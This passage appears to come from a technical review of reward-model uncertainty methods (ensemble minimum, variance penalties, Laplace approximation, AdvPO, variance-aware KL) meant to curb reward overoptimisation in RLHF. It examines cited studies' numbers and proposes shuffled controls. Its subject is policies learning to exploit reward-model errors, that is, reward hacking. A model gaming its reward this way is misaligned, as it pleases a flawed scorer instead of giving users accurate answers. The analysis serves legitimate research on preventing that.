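$$\min_k r_k(x),\qquad \bar r(x)-\lambda\,u(x)^2$$

Best-of-$n$ selection can rank the answers by either score, or by the mean reward minus a multiple of the standard deviation $u(x)$. When the penalty is $\lambda$ times the variance, doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty, because variance is in squared units. A $\lambda$ that suits one reward model may therefore be wrong for another.

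The table shows three networks scoring three answers to the same prompt, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Answer | True reward | Networks' rewards | Mean | Minimum | Mean with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accurate | 2 | 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| B, repetitive | −1 | 9.0, −1.0, −0.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −13.4 |
| C, padded | 0 | 4.2, 3.8, 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.98 |

Between A and B, the mean selects B because one network greatly overrates it, while the minimum and the variance penalty both select A. If C is also available, all three rules select it, because every network overrates it by about the same amount. All the T5 reward models learned to prefer long summaries, and this shared preference could have the same effect.

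Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from a single formula. They imagine an adversary that replaces the believed distribution of rewards, $p$, with a less favourable one, $Q$, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence between them. For an ensemble, the worst case is

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}=-\beta\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-r_k(x)/\beta}\right)$$

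The result is close to the mean when $\beta$ is very large, because the adversary can change little, and it approaches the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the rewards are Gaussian, the formula becomes the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. For answer B, the exact formula gives 1.6 at $\beta=10$, −0.4 at $\beta=1$ and −0.9 at $\beta=0.1$.

The variance penalty in the table corresponds to $\beta=1$, but it gives B a score of −13.4, far below any network's reward. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's rewards can justify such a value. The penalty can also rank one answer above another that every network rates higher. If the networks give one answer rewards of 9, 2 and 2, and another 1, 1 and 1, the second gets the higher penalised score.

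For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which fixes $\lambda$ at $1/(2\beta)$. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, $\lambda$ would be 50 and the exact formula would nearly equal the minimum. They report no experiments, and they say the penalty's usefulness depends on whether the spread tracks real epistemic uncertainty.

Hahami and colleagues also calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. If the members' errors behave like independent Gaussian draws, the estimated variance will be less than a tenth of the true variance for nearly 2% of answers, or more than 200 in 12,500. A policy can therefore exploit errors in the variance as well as errors in the mean.

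### Ensembles with a synthetic judge

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. The researchers treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as the truth. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

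Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the data. The researchers used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers and to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In best-of-$n$ selection with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over the single-model average by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when selection used the ensemble's mean, but not when it used either conservative rule.

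The percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Win rates are easier to interpret, and with noisy labels they show that nearly all of the improvement came from averaging. Answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by a single model 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

Penalising the spread made more difference in reinforcement learning. The next table shows win rates against single reward models of the same size, again with noisy labels.

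| Reward model size | Best-of-$n$, mean | Best-of-$n$, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

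Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between networks during training. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards answers on which the networks disagreed. Validation loss did not predict overoptimisation, since the reward model with the highest loss was not overoptimised while others with lower losses were.

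The synthetic judge limits what these results show about people. Randomly flipped labels don't favour any kind of answer, so the errors they cause can differ between networks and partly average out, but a consistent human bias would not. The gold model can also reward false answers. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on the minimum put Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty put it at 70. The real distance is about 14 miles.

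The ensemble members also shared a pretrained model, as did those of the weaker ensembles in the T5 experiments. Coste and colleagues therefore show that modest diversity can help when a synthetic judge scores the policy, but not that the spread in the members' rewards covers the important errors.

### A Laplace penalty in best-of-n selection

A Laplace approximation gives a more direct test of the spread because it leaves the predicted reward unchanged, so any improvement from the penalty must come from the spread rather than from averaging several networks. Yang and colleagues tested one over the adapter weights of a 70-million-parameter reward model, using the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated 12,500 answers and ranked them by the reward minus a multiple of its standard deviation or variance.

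With the unpenalised reward, the gold score started to fall at large $n$. Both penalties reduced this decline, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at smaller $n$. An ensemble clearly beat the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. Yang and colleagues present these results as curves, without numerical effect sizes. They show several penalty strengths, and choosing the best one from the curves requires gold scores that a real user wouldn't have.

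Best-of-$n$ selection also controls for one alternative explanation. The usual formula for the KL divergence from the original policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 8.4 nats for 12,500 answers, whatever rule ranks them. (Strictly, the formula is an upper bound.) The uncertainty penalty therefore can't succeed just by making this measure of distance smaller. It could still succeed by choosing answers that are more ordinary from the same pool, even if the spread it uses is a poor approximation to the posterior.

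### Optimising against the worst plausible head

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, calculate uncertainty from a single reward model's last-layer features $z(x)$, where $x$ now stands for a prompt and answer together:

$$u(x)=b\sqrt{z(x)^\top M^{-1}z(x)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i z(x_i)z(x_i)^\top$$

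The sum includes both answers in every training pair. The formula resembles the last-layer Laplace approximation without the curvature weights, but it uses each answer's features instead of the difference between two answers' features. It likewise measures only how unfamiliar those features are. The theoretical justification assumes an infinitely wide network, and the researchers tune $b$ by experiment.

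Their method, AdvPO, looks for a policy that does well under the worst head weights within a confidence region. Let $g$ be the policy's average features minus those of a set of reference answers, such as the answers people preferred. Apart from the KL penalty, the policy maximises

$$\hat\theta^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the trained head. This is less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and one has a feature value of 1 while the other has −1. Relative to a reference value of zero, each answer is uncertain, but the average difference is zero. No single change to that feature's weight can lower both rewards, so AdvPO applies no penalty.

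Zhang and colleagues first used a gold model with 13 billion parameters. During ordinary PPO, the uncertainty of a 7-billion-parameter reward model rose along with the gap between its scores and the gold scores. This is weak evidence that the uncertainty detects errors, because both rose as training continued, and answer length or distance from the original policy could show a similar correlation. AdvPO prevented most of the overoptimisation, but its policy also stayed close to the original policy in KL divergence.

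They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarise. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a penalty on each answer against ordinary PPO | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
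| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

On summaries, AdvPO led ordinary PPO by 57 percentage points, but by only 16 when PPO used the same reference answers, so much of the improvement may have come from those answers. The 16-point lead was measured on only 100 posts and has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. On dialogue, AdvPO's lead over PPO with reference answers was 10.5 points, with a margin of error of about 11.

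Zhang and colleagues also chose the final PPO and AdvPO policies differently. For PPO they took the checkpoint with the highest learned reward on validation prompts, which could favour an overoptimised one. For AdvPO they looked for a checkpoint with a high reward where uncertainty was not still rising. Some of AdvPO's benefit may therefore have come from the choice of checkpoint.

AdvPO also beat PPO with a penalty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, by 43 to 30.5 on dialogue and 77 to 20 on summaries. Each model in the ensemble was less than half the size of AdvPO's reward model, so the comparison doesn't show which method estimates uncertainty better when the reward models are equally accurate.

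### Limiting change where the reward is uncertain

Instead of lowering uncertain rewards, a policy can stay closer to its original behaviour on uncertain answers. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, do this by multiplying the usual penalty for each answer by its estimated variance $\sigma^2$. Solving the resulting problem gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\nu}{\beta\sigma^2(x,y)}-1\right)$$

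where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to one. (The paper gives a simpler expression that leaves $\nu$ outside the exponent, which is correct only if all answers have the same variance.) An extremely uncertain answer keeps about 37% of its original probability, however high its estimated reward. The probabilities of more certain answers can change much more.

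The supporting theory shows that this approach can lower the risk of producing a policy worse than the original. In an example with three possible answers, the risk fell from 39% to 0.15%. But the theory assumes that errors average zero for every answer, so it does not cover errors like the shared overrating of answer C.

In the 2024 experiment, Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 policies with each method, starting from the small language model GPT-2. They adjusted the penalty so that both methods ended at the same KL divergence. A larger reward model gave the original policy an average score of 0.19, the variance-aware policies 0.22 and the ordinary policies 0.34. The variance-aware policies had a lower variance, 0.012 compared with 0.06, but improved only a fifth as much.

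Lower variance doesn't necessarily mean lower risk. If the scores were normally distributed, about 39% of the variance-aware policies would score below the original policy's average, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The variance-aware policies would do worse on this measure because their smaller average improvement would outweigh their lower variance.

The 2025 study by Banerjee and colleagues had more favourable results. It trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each method. The variance-aware policies averaged a score of 0.34 and the ordinary ones 0.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, 5% of the variance-aware policies did worse than the original, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones.

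A stronger penalty may explain part of this result. The published algorithm replaces the ordinary penalty weight of 1 with the ensemble's variance, which averaged more than 4 on benchmark answers. Unless another coefficient compensated, the variance-aware policies were penalised much more heavily for moving away from the original policy, which would tend to keep them more similar to one another.

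Six further experiments asked language models, acting as judges, for lower and upper bounds on how pleasing people would find a text. The researchers drew the training reward at random from that range and treated the midpoint as the true reward. The share of policies that did worse than the original policy fell in every experiment, from 36% to 7% in the best and from 29% to 24% in two of the others. Average scores did not change significantly. These experiments test the algorithm only with errors that average zero by design, so they provide little evidence about spreads from reward ensembles.

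### What a successful penalty shows

If a surrogate posterior were exact, a user who wanted the highest expected reward would maximise its mean, because the mean already allows for the chance that the reward is lower than it seems. Penalising the spread could still make sense for a user who wanted to avoid bad outcomes, but it shouldn't raise the average true reward. When it does, the surrogate's mean is probably too high on answers with a large spread. The spread then contains useful information about errors, but the surrogate is not an accurate posterior.

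An uncertainty estimate may only indicate that an answer is unusual. The formula used by Zhang and colleagues doesn't depend on the preference labels, yet using it as a penalty appeared to improve policies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) goes further by penalising atypical answers without a distribution over rewards. It compares selecting answers by the reward alone, by the penalty alone and by both. The penalty is trained on a single set of school mathematics problems, and the tests include other kinds of problem.

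Comparing true rewards at the same KL divergence would help separate these explanations in reinforcement learning. Researchers would tune the KL penalty in ordinary training so that it ends at the same divergence as training with the uncertainty penalty. Banerjee and Gopalan did this in 2024, and their variance-aware policies had the lower average score. Coste and colleagues plotted gold scores against KL divergence, which allows a rough comparison, but they chose each method's KL coefficient for its final performance instead of matching the divergences.

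Two policies with the same KL divergence from their starting point can produce different kinds of answers, so one policy's answers may be further from the reward model's training data than the other's. *Pessimism's Paradox* argues that keeping a policy closer to its starting point in the first stage of training can even increase reward hacking in the second. It would therefore help to match policies on how typical their answers are, as well as on KL divergence.

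Shuffling the uncertainties would test whether it matters which answers are penalised. In best-of-$n$ selection, researchers would keep each answer's mean reward but randomly swap the uncertainties among answers to the same prompt. Even a random penalty might reduce overoptimisation, because it makes selection by the reward less strict. If the real uncertainties work no better than the shuffled ones, there is no benefit from matching them to individual answers.

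A more informative shuffled control would exchange spreads only between answers of similar length and similar probability under the original policy. This would keep most of the link between spread and familiarity but remove any other information about which answers the reward model overrates. The papers by Coste, Yang, Zhang and Banerjee, each with co-authors, report neither kind of shuffled control. In best-of-$n$ experiments, these controls would take little extra computation, because the answers and their gold scores already exist and only the ranking has to change.
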